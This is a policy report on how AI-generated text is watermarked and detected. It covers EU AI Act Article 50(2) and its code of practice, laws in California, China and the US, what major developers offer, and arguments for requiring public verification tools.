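Article 50(2) requires the marking and detection methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can take into account the type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a method is effective if it lets people tell an AI system's output from other content. It is reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions, robust if it keeps working after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works across different companies' systems.

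The words "technically feasible" qualify these four requirements but don't appear in the sentence that requires a mark. A provider can therefore argue that its watermark can't be expected to survive a thorough rewrite. It would have more trouble arguing that it can leave text unmarked because text watermarks are weak.

Feasibility is an objective test, so a small company can't escape the duty by saying it lacks engineers if the technology exists and would work in its system. But no company has to use a method that is still experimental or not yet available. The robust signatures of Lin and colleagues would be a clear example, because their paper gives proofs but no tests on a real model. SynthID-Text is free to download, so a provider would struggle to claim that no text watermark is available. The standard also rises over time, because providers must update their methods as accepted practice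 improves.

Neither the Article, the guidelines nor the European Commission's code of practice sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. The code does require companies that sign it to show low error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, including texts from other sources. They must also test what happens after paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, word substitutions, and swaps of letters for lookalike characters.

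Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use their own internal ones. The authorities can review the results, but the code doesn't clearly require providers to publish them. A company that detects 80% of its 200-token texts and one that detects 40% could both claim to comply. To challenge the second company, a regulator would probably have to show that a better method was already accepted practice and would have worked for that company's model.

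### August or December?

Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and amended the deadline for some providers. Those with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, because lawmakers wanted to give them time to adapt without disrupting the market. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from the start.

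If a student generated an essay in October 2026 with a chatbot that had been on the market since 2025, the provider may not yet have had to mark the text. Providers also don't have to go back and mark text their systems generated before August 2026. A negative result therefore gives a teacher little evidence that the student wrote the essay, even if the provider has followed the law.

### Who can punish a provider?

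The European Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose model and product are developed by the same company, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the small company's essay-writing app.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises and order the company to give access to its AI systems. It can also accept a company's promise to fix a problem and make that promise binding. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so a journalist who can't find a way to check a chatbot's text could file a complaint. If a national authority refers a case, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

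The maximum fine for breaking Article 50(2) is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so an app developer with a turnover of €5 million faces a fine of at most €150,000.

The AI Office can also charge a company for each day it fails to comply with an order. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. This may worry a large provider more than a single fine, because the total keeps growing until the company complies.

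The extra time for existing systems has only just run out, as Jarovsky (2026) pointed out on 2 December in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The AI Office appears to have issued no fines under Article 50(2) so far. It has to publish its decisions when it finds a violation, so a fine would be public, but the Office could be questioning companies without announcing it.

### What the code requires for plain text

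The code of practice turns the general terms of Article 50 into specific steps. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Article's duties bind everyone they cover, according to the European Commission. The law firm Morais Leitão reports that the Commission gave its opinion on the code on 8 July 2026, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate the next day. Signatories can now use the code to show compliance.

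The code requires most content to have both signed metadata in the file and a watermark in the content itself. "Free-form text", which people can copy without a file, needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Freshfields notes that this exception was new in the final version of the code.

Text in a Word document, PDF or web page still needs both layers. If a chatbot exports an essay as a Word file, the file should therefore contain a signed record that AI generated it, normally with a timestamp. A teacher who received the original file could learn when the model produced the essay without searching a log.

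The European Commission's code exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires it for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to the code, the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text. The teacher's 400-token essay is well above the threshold. A 100-word answer to a homework question is below it, so a provider could leave that answer unmarked and still comply with the code.

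Logging is optional. The code suggests that it may suit text better than images or audio, but a provider can't rely on a log alone. The endpoint Krishna and colleagues proposed, which only searches past outputs, would therefore not be enough.

The code creates no general duty to store users' prompts, but a provider that does keep a log must give users control over what it records and how long it keeps them. This protects someone like Maria Alvarez, who asked a chatbot for a letter about her epilepsy. It may also let a student switch off logging before generating an essay, depending on how the provider applies the rule.

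Classifiers are optional too. The code's drafters thought methods for detecting unmarked AI text weren't yet mature enough to meet the Article's requirements. A provider can offer a classifier as an extra, but not as a substitute for watermarking.

### What a check may cost

Under the European Commission's code, providers can supply a detector by publishing a specification that lets others build one, releasing a program that people can run themselves, or offering an online service. Only the online service is a verification endpoint in the usual sense. A program on a teacher's own computer would keep an essay private, but it might make the mark easier to remove or forge.

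The detector must normally be free, whatever form it takes. A provider may charge only if its system has fewer than a million monthly users and the detector is expensive to run. Even then, it can charge only for requests above a reasonable number from the same user, and the fee must be proportionate to its costs.

Some users never have to pay, however many texts they check:

- regulators and law enforcement authorities;
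- media organisations and fact-checkers;
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content online platforms must give priority;
- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions;
- civil society organisations.

Suppose a start-up has 200,000 monthly users and a detector that costs a lot to run. It could charge a shop that checks 50,000 product reviews a day, but not a school that wants to check every essay its pupils hand in. ChatGPT's detector would have to be free for both, although the code allows ordinary security measures such as rate limits.

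### Does everyone get access?

Summaries of the code differ on whether access to less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, must be restricted. The law firm PLMJ writes that access "will be restricted to specialists", but the European Commission's code only says that providers "may" restrict it. The code defines "will" as mandatory and "may" as optional.

The code's general rule is that the public must have access to a system's detector if they may come across the system's output. Free-form text is an exception to the extent that its watermark is less reliable and the results could mislead people. A provider can limit its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, but it must give those experts access.

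The list of experts is almost the same as the list of users who never pay, and it includes educational organisations. A school can therefore expect access once the provider has verified it. A parent, a voter, or a student accused of using AI has no such guarantee, although the student could ask her school to repeat the check.

The code sets no end date for this temporary restriction, which lasts until more reliable detectors have become the state of the art. This creates an awkward incentive, because a provider with a poor detector has a better reason to keep it from the public than a provider with a good one. A company that advertised a 95% detection rate for the teacher's 400-token essay would struggle to justify withholding the results from her as too unreliable.

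The exception might not survive a legal challenge. The European Commission's guidelines describe everyone likely to see AI-generated content as a beneficiary of Article 50(2), and the Article makes no exception for text. But the Commission has approved a code that does, so a provider that follows the code has a strong defence. The code states that signing it doesn't conclusively prove compliance, however, and the court could decide that the public is entitled to more than the code requires.

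### Who has signed?

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the part of the code for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI aren't on the list. The part for organisations that use AI systems has 219 signatories. Some signed both parts, so the total is 266.

The list of providers includes the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Some signatories probably build their services on other companies' models and will rely on those companies' detectors.

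A provider that hasn't signed the code still has to obey Article 50(2). It must show that its own methods are good enough, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. It can also expect more requests for information. The authorities will mainly check whether signatories have done what the code requires, and may reduce a fine for those that made a serious effort.

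As the European Commission says, the code adds no legal obligations to those in the AI Act, but in practice even companies that refuse to sign will have to explain where their methods fall short of it. A rule such as the 200-token threshold could therefore become standard across the industry. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years.

### California's detector leaves out text

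California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, comes closer than the EU law to describing a public verification endpoint. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users.

These companies must offer a free detection tool that lets people upload content or give a web address. Other software must also be able to use it. The tool reports any information it finds about the system that made the content, but it must not reveal personal information about the user. A company can limit access only to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its system.

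These requirements cover images, video and audio, but not text. The original bill, introduced in January 2024, would also have let people ask a provider whether its system had created a text, but lawmakers removed text before passing the bill.

For the media it covers, the Act also requires a hidden mark giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Companies must also let users add a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A teacher in California could use the tool to check a picture in a student's essay, but the Act doesn't require the company to provide a way to check the text.

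### China relies on labels

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text. Many services that generate text, including chatbots and writing tools, must add a visible notice, either within the text (at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle) or prominently next to it on the screen. Under the national standard that accompanies the measures, a notice within the text must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and a word such as "generated".

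Providers must also add a hidden label to the metadata of the files their systems generate. The label identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text copied from a file may therefore carry no hidden label, and the user can delete the visible one, although the measures prohibit maliciously removing labels.

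Online platforms must check for the metadata when users post files. If they find it, they must tell readers that AI generated the content. If it is missing but they find other signs of AI generation, they must label the content as suspected AI output. The measures do not give individual readers, such as teachers, a detector they can use themselves.

The measures also let a provider supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it and the provider makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. The provider must record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. These records could help the authorities trace an unlabelled text, but the measures don't require the provider to store the text itself or let the public search the records.

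### A bill in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires providers to mark AI-generated text or offer a detector for it. The COPIED Act, which a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced in April 2025, would direct the standards agency NIST to help develop standards for recording where content came from, for watermarking, and for detecting synthetic content, including text.

Starting two years after it became law, the bill would require companies that sell tools for creating synthetic content to let users attach information showing that AI made the content. If a user did, the company would have to make the information machine-readable and take reasonable steps to stop people from removing it. The bill would not require a public detector. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

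Leaving the choice to the user may work for a photographer or journalist who wants to be open about using AI. But like an opt-in log, it would miss people who want to hide that they use it.

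## What have developers made available?

As of early December 2026, no major AI developer appears to let the general public check whether its models produced a text. Anthropic and OpenAI offer text detectors only to people and organisations they approve. Google marks text from Gemini, but its public detector covers only images, video and audio.

### Anthropic marks text everywhere

Anthropic lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 3. It committed to watermarking text from every model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, starting on the day of launch, and it has been adding the watermark to older models.

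The mark applies worldwide and in all of Anthropic's products, including the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude. It also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. If a student uses an essay-writing app built on Claude, a school with access to Anthropic's detector could therefore recognise the text without knowing about the app.

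*Watermarks Without Verification* reports that users cannot opt out of watermarking. The software marks everything the model writes in the same way, whether the user asked for a full draft or a corrected comma.

Anthropic discloses that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, if someone changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top-p and top-k, which limit sampling to the most probable tokens. Ordinary chat users rarely see these settings, but programmers often change them. An app that runs Sonnet 4.5 at a lower temperature than usual could produce essays with no dependable mark without the student or teacher knowing.

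The list also doesn't show when marking began for each older model. Suppose a student generated an essay with Haiku 4.5 in September and the detector finds nothing. The school can't tell whether marking hadn't started yet or the student reworded the essay. Adding a start date next to each model would fix this with almost no effort.

### Who can query Anthropic's detector?

On 13 August, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Anthropic had not released a detector. The company now has one in private preview, but it is not open to the public. Regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access through an online form, as can selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

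The list closely follows the European Commission's code. A digital rights group in Brazil might not qualify, although text from Claude carries the same mark there. Anthropic says it plans to expand access, but it gives no date and doesn't say whether the public will be included.

A positive result from Anthropic's detector means that the text "may have been processed by Claude". The company's public description mentions no score, date or model name. Anthropic warns that the mark doesn't identify the author, and that the detector may miss text that is very short, heavily edited or produced through a feature that doesn't support marking.

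These warnings are fair, but they contain no numbers. Anthropic doesn't say how short "very short" is, so a teacher with a 100-word answer can't tell whether it's worth checking. It also hasn't published a detection rate or a false positive rate. An approved school could measure both by submitting a few hundred essays of known origin, ideally before using the detector on any student's work.

### OpenAI marks text in the EU

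In August, Axios described OpenAI's watermarking as focused mainly on images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. Rijo reported that OpenAI would add it over the following weeks to text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for eligible EU users on every plan. OpenAI didn't say what makes a user or a text eligible. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, most of the EU rollout should now be finished.

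Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text remains unmarked by default. OpenAI wrote that starting in one region would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". This is a reasonable approach, but text crosses borders easily. If someone in London uses ChatGPT to write a product review and posts it on a German website, anyone who checks the review will find no OpenAI watermark.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark in any country, but only for certain models, which the announcement didn't name. App makers in the EU have a legal reason to do so, but an app maker whose customers want to hide their use of AI has a strong incentive to leave it off, at least outside the EU. OpenAI is also working with cloud companies that resell its models, whereas Anthropic's mark already covers its cloud partners.

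OpenAI opened applications for access to its detector on the day of the announcement. It grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case. It kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation, which is good for privacy. But it also doesn't give scores, so researchers can't combine weak evidence from many texts.

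OpenAI is more open than Anthropic about errors. It disclosed its detection rates for psychology passages and said that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. It also reported that detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A company trying to make its detector look good would probably have left out both of the last two results.

OpenAI's comparison with other watermarks is less useful. The company said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but the announcement gave no figures. Google and Meta have also reported that their own watermarks did best. In its technical report, which *TextSeal2* (2026) cites, OpenAI calls the method "entropy-calibrated", which suggests that it adjusts for how much choice the model has at each word. OpenAI has promised to add details to the report and open-source the technology,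 so outsiders may be able to test its claim.

### Google's detector doesn't take text

Google has marked text for longer than either company. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, Google has put SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It is less clear whether text that businesses generate through Google's API is also marked.

Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. The public version handles images, video and audio, but not text. When Google announced the tool in May 2025, for a waiting list of journalists and researchers, it said the tool could also check text, so some early testers may have been able to check text from Gemini.

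Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, including a detector. Developers can use it with their own keys to mark and recognise text from their own models. The release does not include Google's key, so a teacher could not use it to check whether an essay came from Gemini. It would not recognise Claude's text either, because Anthropic uses a version of the same method with its own key.

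The release has let researchers test SynthID-Text on downloadable models, but *Watermarks Without Verification* found no published error rates for Gemini's text as of September. Google's large live test on Gemini measured whether users liked the answers, not whether a detector could recognise them.

### Meta and the rest

Meta's position is harder to establish. Its researchers published TextSeal in May 2026 and released the code. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, listed TextSeal among the watermarks that companies use in production, along with those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They didn't name the Meta products that use it. They also wrote that current text watermarks have no public detector, which would include Meta's.

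Slower generation is unlikely to be what keeps Meta from marking more text, since Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal adds at most 0.3% to the time spent choosing words. They also give a commercial reason for marking text. Companies sometimes train a new model on a rival's output, which is called distillation. If that output carries TextSeal, the new model picks up a trace of the pattern, and the rival can test for it. A developer that marks text for this reason benefits even if teachers can never check an essay for the mark, and has a good reason to keep its key secret.

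There is no clear public evidence that Mistral or xAI, the developer of Grok, marks its models' text or offers a text detector. Mistral has signed the code, which commits it to doing both. xAI hasn't signed, but the AI Act still applies to its products in the EU.

There is even less evidence about Chinese developers. Chinese law requires visible notices and labels in file metadata, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can provide without embedding a watermark in the wording. It is unknown whether they add one for European users.

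Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* suggests that companies have moved slowly even on images and video, where detection is easier than for text. In August 2026, Indicator, which covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the company behind Grok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. Seven companies didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a tool that recognised every image made by its own generator.

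The count is out of date because the census took place soon after the new rules came into force, and some companies have launched tools since. But its results are still a reason not to assume that a detector works just because a company has released one. Most of these companies couldn't recognise all of their own pictures, even though a mark in an image doesn't have to survive in a few hundred words.

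### A school in Lisbon and a school in Boston

Suppose a teacher in Lisbon has 120 essays of 400 tokens each. Students wrote 80 of them, ChatGPT wrote 20, and Claude and Gemini wrote 10 each. Anthropic and OpenAI have approved her school, and nobody has edited the AI-written essays.

If OpenAI's best published figure, 95%, holds for her subject, its detector finds 19 of the 20 ChatGPT essays and wrongly flags about one of the other 100. Anthropic's detector should find some of the Claude essays, but without a published rate she can't tell whether it will find nine or four. She has no way to check for Gemini, so she misses all ten Gemini essays. If the students who used ChatGPT had each changed a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detector might find only three of their essays.

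A teacher in Boston with the same mix of essays would do much worse. ChatGPT doesn't mark text there by default, so OpenAI's detector would find none of the 20. At a 1% false positive rate, it would still flag about one of the 120 essays, and any flag would be a mistake. A provider that marks text in only some countries should therefore say so next to each result, because the same result means something different in Boston than in Lisbon.

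The Claude essays are the exception. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, so the Boston teacher would be as likely to find them as the Lisbon teacher.

If the essays in the Lisbon example are in Portuguese, even that example overstates the detectors' accuracy. In September, *Watermarks Without Verification* found that no company had reported results separately by language. The OpenAI figures that Rijo reported vary by subject, length and editing.

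### What can outsiders confirm?

Outsiders can confirm very little about these systems without the companies' help. *Watermarks Without Verification* identifies one exception, Anthropic's claim that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can test this by inspecting Claude's text character by character and counting the tokens on the bill. People have looked for hidden characters, and their findings are consistent with Anthropic's account.

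Other details stay private, including how strong the watermark is. A provider can switch the watermark off wherever the model has little choice of words, since marking those tokens achieves almost nothing and, with some methods, can break code. As of September, no provider had disclosed whether it does this or how much of its output goes unmarked as a result. If a company skipped every token with a probability above 95%, a history essay might carry a normal watermark while a set of maths answers carried hardly any. A user who got a negative result for the maths would have no way of knowing that the test had little chance of detecting a watermark in it.

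Publishing that threshold would barely help a cheat, because the usual way to remove a watermark is to paraphrase the whole text, which works without knowing any of the settings. Keeping the key secret is easier to justify.

### The EUobserver investigation

In an investigation for the news site EUobserver, Fred Byrne reported that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had generated a text. EUobserver published it on 2 December 2026, the day the extra time for existing systems ran out.

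Under the companies' access terms, a reader with no professional standing can't submit a paragraph to Anthropic or OpenAI for checking, and Google's public page isn't meant for text. Part of the problem is technical, because text watermarks are weak on short or edited passages, and opening a web page wouldn't fix that. But OpenAI has also chosen to keep a working detector off the public web, and could release it if it were willing to accept the errors.

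Aaronson told Byrne he was disappointed by the lack of effective public tools, but he had been more cheerful in August, when Anthropic's announcement came out. "It looks to my surprise like this is actually happening," he wrote on his blog, thanking the EU. He asked readers not to write their comments with Claude and hoped he would eventually be able to catch anyone who did. He could probably apply for access now because he is a university researcher, but most people who run a blog couldn't.

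### How close is this to a full endpoint?

The table compares the main services against an endpoint with every proposed feature. Exact scores help forgers, so a missing score isn't necessarily a fault. A dash means the feature doesn't apply because the service doesn't accept text.

| Service | Open to all | Covers text | Gives a score | Gives a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full endpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
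| Anthropic's watermark detector | No, approved organisations and researchers | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's file checker | Yes | No | — | — |
| OpenAI's text detector | No, approved researchers and expert organisations | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's image and audio checker | Yes | No | — | — |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Yes | No | — | — |
| Google's open-source SynthID-Text | Yes | Only text marked with the user's own key | Yes | No |
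| Meta's open-source TextSeal | Yes | Only text marked with the user's own key | Yes | No |

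## Should developers be required to provide one?

The EU requires providers to offer a text detector but lets them limit it to experts for now. California, China and the US federal government don't require one for text. Whether governments should go as far as the EU, or further, depends on how much good a detector does and whether developers would offer one anyway.

Knott and colleagues, a group of twelve researchers that includes the prominent computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, set out a detailed case for a legal duty in 2023. Their argument has four steps:

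1. Readers often need to know whether a person or a machine produced a text.
2. As models improve, software will find it harder to tell from the text alone.
3. Reliable detection will therefore depend on something the provider does when the model writes, such as adding a watermark or keeping a log.
4. Only the organisation that builds the model can arrange this, so the duty should fall on that organisation.

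### Why would readers need to know?

Knott and colleagues argue that people assess a text differently once they know its origin, without claiming that human writing is better. A teacher wants to know how much a student learned, and an employer wants to know how much work a contractor did. A patient who gets written advice from a doctor may want to know how carefully the doctor checked it for errors.

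They compare this to food labels. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but sometimes their need is strong enough to justify requiring the seller to tell them. Labels alone wouldn't be enough for text, because someone who wants to pass off a model's work as their own will leave the label off. A detector lets the reader check without that person's help.

Readers need a way to check whether AI wrote a text, but the answer is only a clue to how carefully someone reviewed it. A contractor may have checked every line of an AI-written report and barely glanced at one that a junior colleague wrote. A detector is therefore most useful for deciding when to ask more questions.

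### Do the other steps hold up?

The prediction about style has been the least accurate so far. In 2023, Knott and colleagues expected detectors that rely on the text alone to get worse rapidly, but by 2025 the best commercial classifier had error rates close to zero in one test. The prediction could still come true, because a developer can train its next model to avoid any difference that a classifier finds between human and AI text.

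If classifiers stay this good, the case for requiring developers to provide an endpoint is weaker, because a teacher who only wants to know whether any AI wrote an essay can buy a classifier. She would still need the developer's help to find out which model wrote it, or to check a result for a student whose writing the classifier tends to mislabel.

A provider can detect its own model's text in ways that nobody else can. But this detection is not reliable, because a thorough paraphrase defeats most watermarks.

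The fact that only the developer can provide a verification endpoint creates a duty to do so only if the benefit justifies the burden. The developer profits from the product that creates the problem, and it can add a watermark with far less effort than millions of readers would need to investigate texts one by one. That is a decent reason to put the duty on the developer, as long as the detector works well enough to be worth having.

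Knott and colleagues would put the duty on the developer of the underlying model, not on the makers of apps that use it. The EU's AI Act puts it on whoever provides the finished system. Putting the duty on model developers would leave regulators with far fewer companies to watch. It would also give OpenAI a reason to turn its watermark on by default for businesses that build on its models.

### No detector, no release

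Under the proposed rule, an organisation that develops a model for public use would have to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing the model, then offer the detector to the public for free. The rule would exempt models that a client company uses only internally, as well as simpler tools such as spellcheckers.

Making the detector a condition of release gives the rule much of its force, because a company that can't launch until its detector works has a strong reason to fix it quickly. Article 50(2) of the AI Act sets no such condition, so a company can launch first and argue with the regulator later, when the model may already have written billions of unmarked pages.

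Knott and colleagues would require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the tricks people use at the time, and leave the choice of method to the developer. A developer could switch from a watermark to a log, or combine the two, without waiting for parliament to amend the law. This flexibility matters because people find new ways to defeat every method, and a law that had prescribed the best watermark of 2023 would now be holding back better ones.

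The drawback is that someone still has to decide what "reliable" means. The proposal leaves acceptable error rates to those who interpret the law, and insists only that developers test detectors on text they weren't trained on. A loose interpretation might block no new language models, but a strict one might block all of them, because no current watermark dependably survives a good paraphrase.

### From a 2023 report to the EU's code

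The group first proposed the rule in July 2023, in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that advises governments. That version covered only new models that advanced the state of the art. By October, the group had extended it to any model intended for public use.

The report's precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages between February and November 2019. Before releasing the full version, OpenAI and outside partners studied how well people and software could recognise its text. Classifiers were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had customised the model for a particular subject. This shows that a developer can test detection before a launch, but OpenAI was free to decide whether the results were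 good enough, and it went on to release the full model.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues wrote in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024) that their proposal had influenced the new EU and US directives. That is their own assessment, but Article 50(2), like the proposal, requires detectable output without naming a method. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa and one of the group's leaders, later became a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the EU code's rules for providers.

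The code differs from the 2023 proposal in two ways. It requires a watermark in longer free-form text, so a developer can't rely on a log alone, although the group had written that logs deserved more attention. It also lets providers keep their text detectors from the public, whereas the group wanted anyone to be able to use them.

### Who would have to use the detectors?

The 2024 article also asks who should use detectors once reliable ones exist. The group expects schools and many companies to adopt them without a law, because their reputations depend on knowing who did the work. It proposes new duties for three kinds of company:

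- Newspapers and broadcasters should check everything they publish and flag what AI generated. The group calls this a moral duty and asks governments to consider making it a legal one.
- Social media companies should have to check every post. They would label AI-generated posts, show fewer posts from accounts that use AI to churn out content for advertising money, and remove networks of fake accounts that push one message. They would also report how much AI content they carry.
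- Search engines should flag AI-generated websites or rank them lower, and leave out sites that publish a lot of AI text without saying so.

The group also suggests letting social media users choose not to see AI-generated posts at all. It argues that moderating such posts may raise fewer free-speech problems, because a person who posts text that a model wrote from scratch didn't express it. That seems too quick, since someone who asks a model to put a complaint about their landlord into words still means what the post says. The group accepts that a person's rights grow with their involvement, but a detector can't measure how involved they were.

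Automatic checks on every post are much riskier than an endpoint that people use when they have doubts. Even with a low false positive rate, a busy platform would mislabel many human-written posts, and most posts are too short for a watermark test. Until detectors improve a lot, the duties on newspapers look far more practical than those on social media.

### Would developers do it without a law?

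According to Columbia Journalism Review, several companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House in the summer of 2023 they would develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". Knott and colleagues pointed out that the initiative covered audio and visual content, not text.

A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark and detector that it hadn't released. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI had discussed the project internally for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. It was supposedly 99.9% effective on long enough texts, but that figure is hard to interpret without a text length and a false positive rate. The detection rates OpenAI published in 2026 for its new watermark are lower.

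The Journal's report also described two surveys from April 2023, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported a detection tool by four to one. This is probably the poll of 18,000 people that OpenAI (2024) mentions in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% thought detection would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

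OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), where it confirmed that the watermark existed and was still under consideration. The company had put images and audio first because it thought they posed higher risks. It called the text watermark highly accurate, even after some paraphrasing, but "trivial" to defeat by having another model reword the text. It also worried about stigma for non-native English speakers and about the total number of false positives if people checked huge amounts of text.

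These are serious concerns, and later research supports most of them. But OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the risk of losing users, which the Journal reported was part of the internal debate.

The condition "and a rival didn't" matters. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and 10% of users would switch to avoid a watermark. If only one company marks its text, it loses 10 million users to the other. If both do, neither loses anyone to the other. But each company does better without a watermark whatever its rival does, so both leave it off unless a rule binds them both. Willison concluded, more pessimistically, that watermarking is not only a competitive disadvantage but also ineffective, because determined cheats can pick a model that doesn't mark its text. In a 2024 article, Knott and colleagues treat the episode as evidence for a general rule.

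Events since then mostly support them. Google marked Gemini's text before it had to, but it hasn't given the public a way to check that text. Anthropic says it added its watermark to comply with the AI Act, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) also credits the law. OpenAI launched its text watermark two months after the Act's duty took effect, and only in the EU by default.

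### People who are determined to deceive

Critics argue that a mandate would catch only careless or honest people. A propagandist can avoid detection by running an open-weight model with no watermark, and a student can have a second model reword an essay that the first model wrote.

Knott and colleagues accept that no detector will be perfect. They expect a contest in which both sides keep improving, like the one between search engines and people who try to manipulate rankings. Srinivasan similarly aims only to make evasion hard enough that detectors can identify most AI-generated content, mainly from popular models.

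How well a verification endpoint works depends on how people respond to it. Suppose 100 students hand in essays written by a model, 70 of them unchanged and 30 thoroughly paraphrased. A detector that recognises 95% of the unchanged essays and 10% of the paraphrased ones will find about 70. If students learn about the detector and half of the 70 start paraphrasing too, it will find only about 40. That is still useful to a school, but it does little against an organised disinformation campaign, whose members have the time and skill to avoid detection. Preventing such campaigns is therefore a poor main reason to require endpoints for text.

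### The protests over Claude

After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of it. Business Insider interviewed four of them, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed its report in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). One of the four, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had been paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that the mark would remain even if he used Claude only to translate his own words, check spelling or correct citations. He said he was switching to other tools, including Grok.

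In Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out*, a blogger said he was "furious". He had written his book himself and used Claude for editing and research.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks such people are right to be upset but blame the wrong target. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that the EU wrote its rule out of fear of deepfakes, which haven't become much of a problem, and that the rule gives the many people who are hostile to any use of AI a tool for accusing others. A watermark shows whether someone used AI, but not how. Masnick is concerned about people who use AI sensibly, as he does when he has it review his own articles, and has no sympathy for cheats who fear getting caught.

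Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* gives the example of a researcher who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The researcher's paper would carry the same kind of mark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote on its own.

A model that makes only a few corrections to a person's text leaves almost no watermark, so these fears are justified mainly for translation and heavy editing. A provider could word its results carefully and also leave out the watermark when the user did most of the work. The 2024 article suggests leaving it out when someone asks a model to tidy up a draft.

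Anthropic marks everything, including standard edits. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that the AI Act neither requires nor forbids marking standard edits, and thinks it reasonable at Anthropic's scale not to separate them from other output. Marking everything is simpler, but lawmakers exempted editing for a reason, and a future mandate could require providers to leave edited text unmarked where they can.

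The protests also cast some doubt on OpenAI's survey. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. Only a few days had passed, and the company had an interest in reporting no rise, but people who tell a survey they would use a product less don't always use it less.

### False accusations and false reassurance

A mandate would lead more people to use detectors, so even a low error rate could harm many people. Suppose students in one country hand in 10 million honest essays a year, and schools check them all. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would reduce that to 1,000, but by the bell-curve estimate used earlier for aggregators, it would also cut the detection rate for a 400-token essay from 95% to about 60%.

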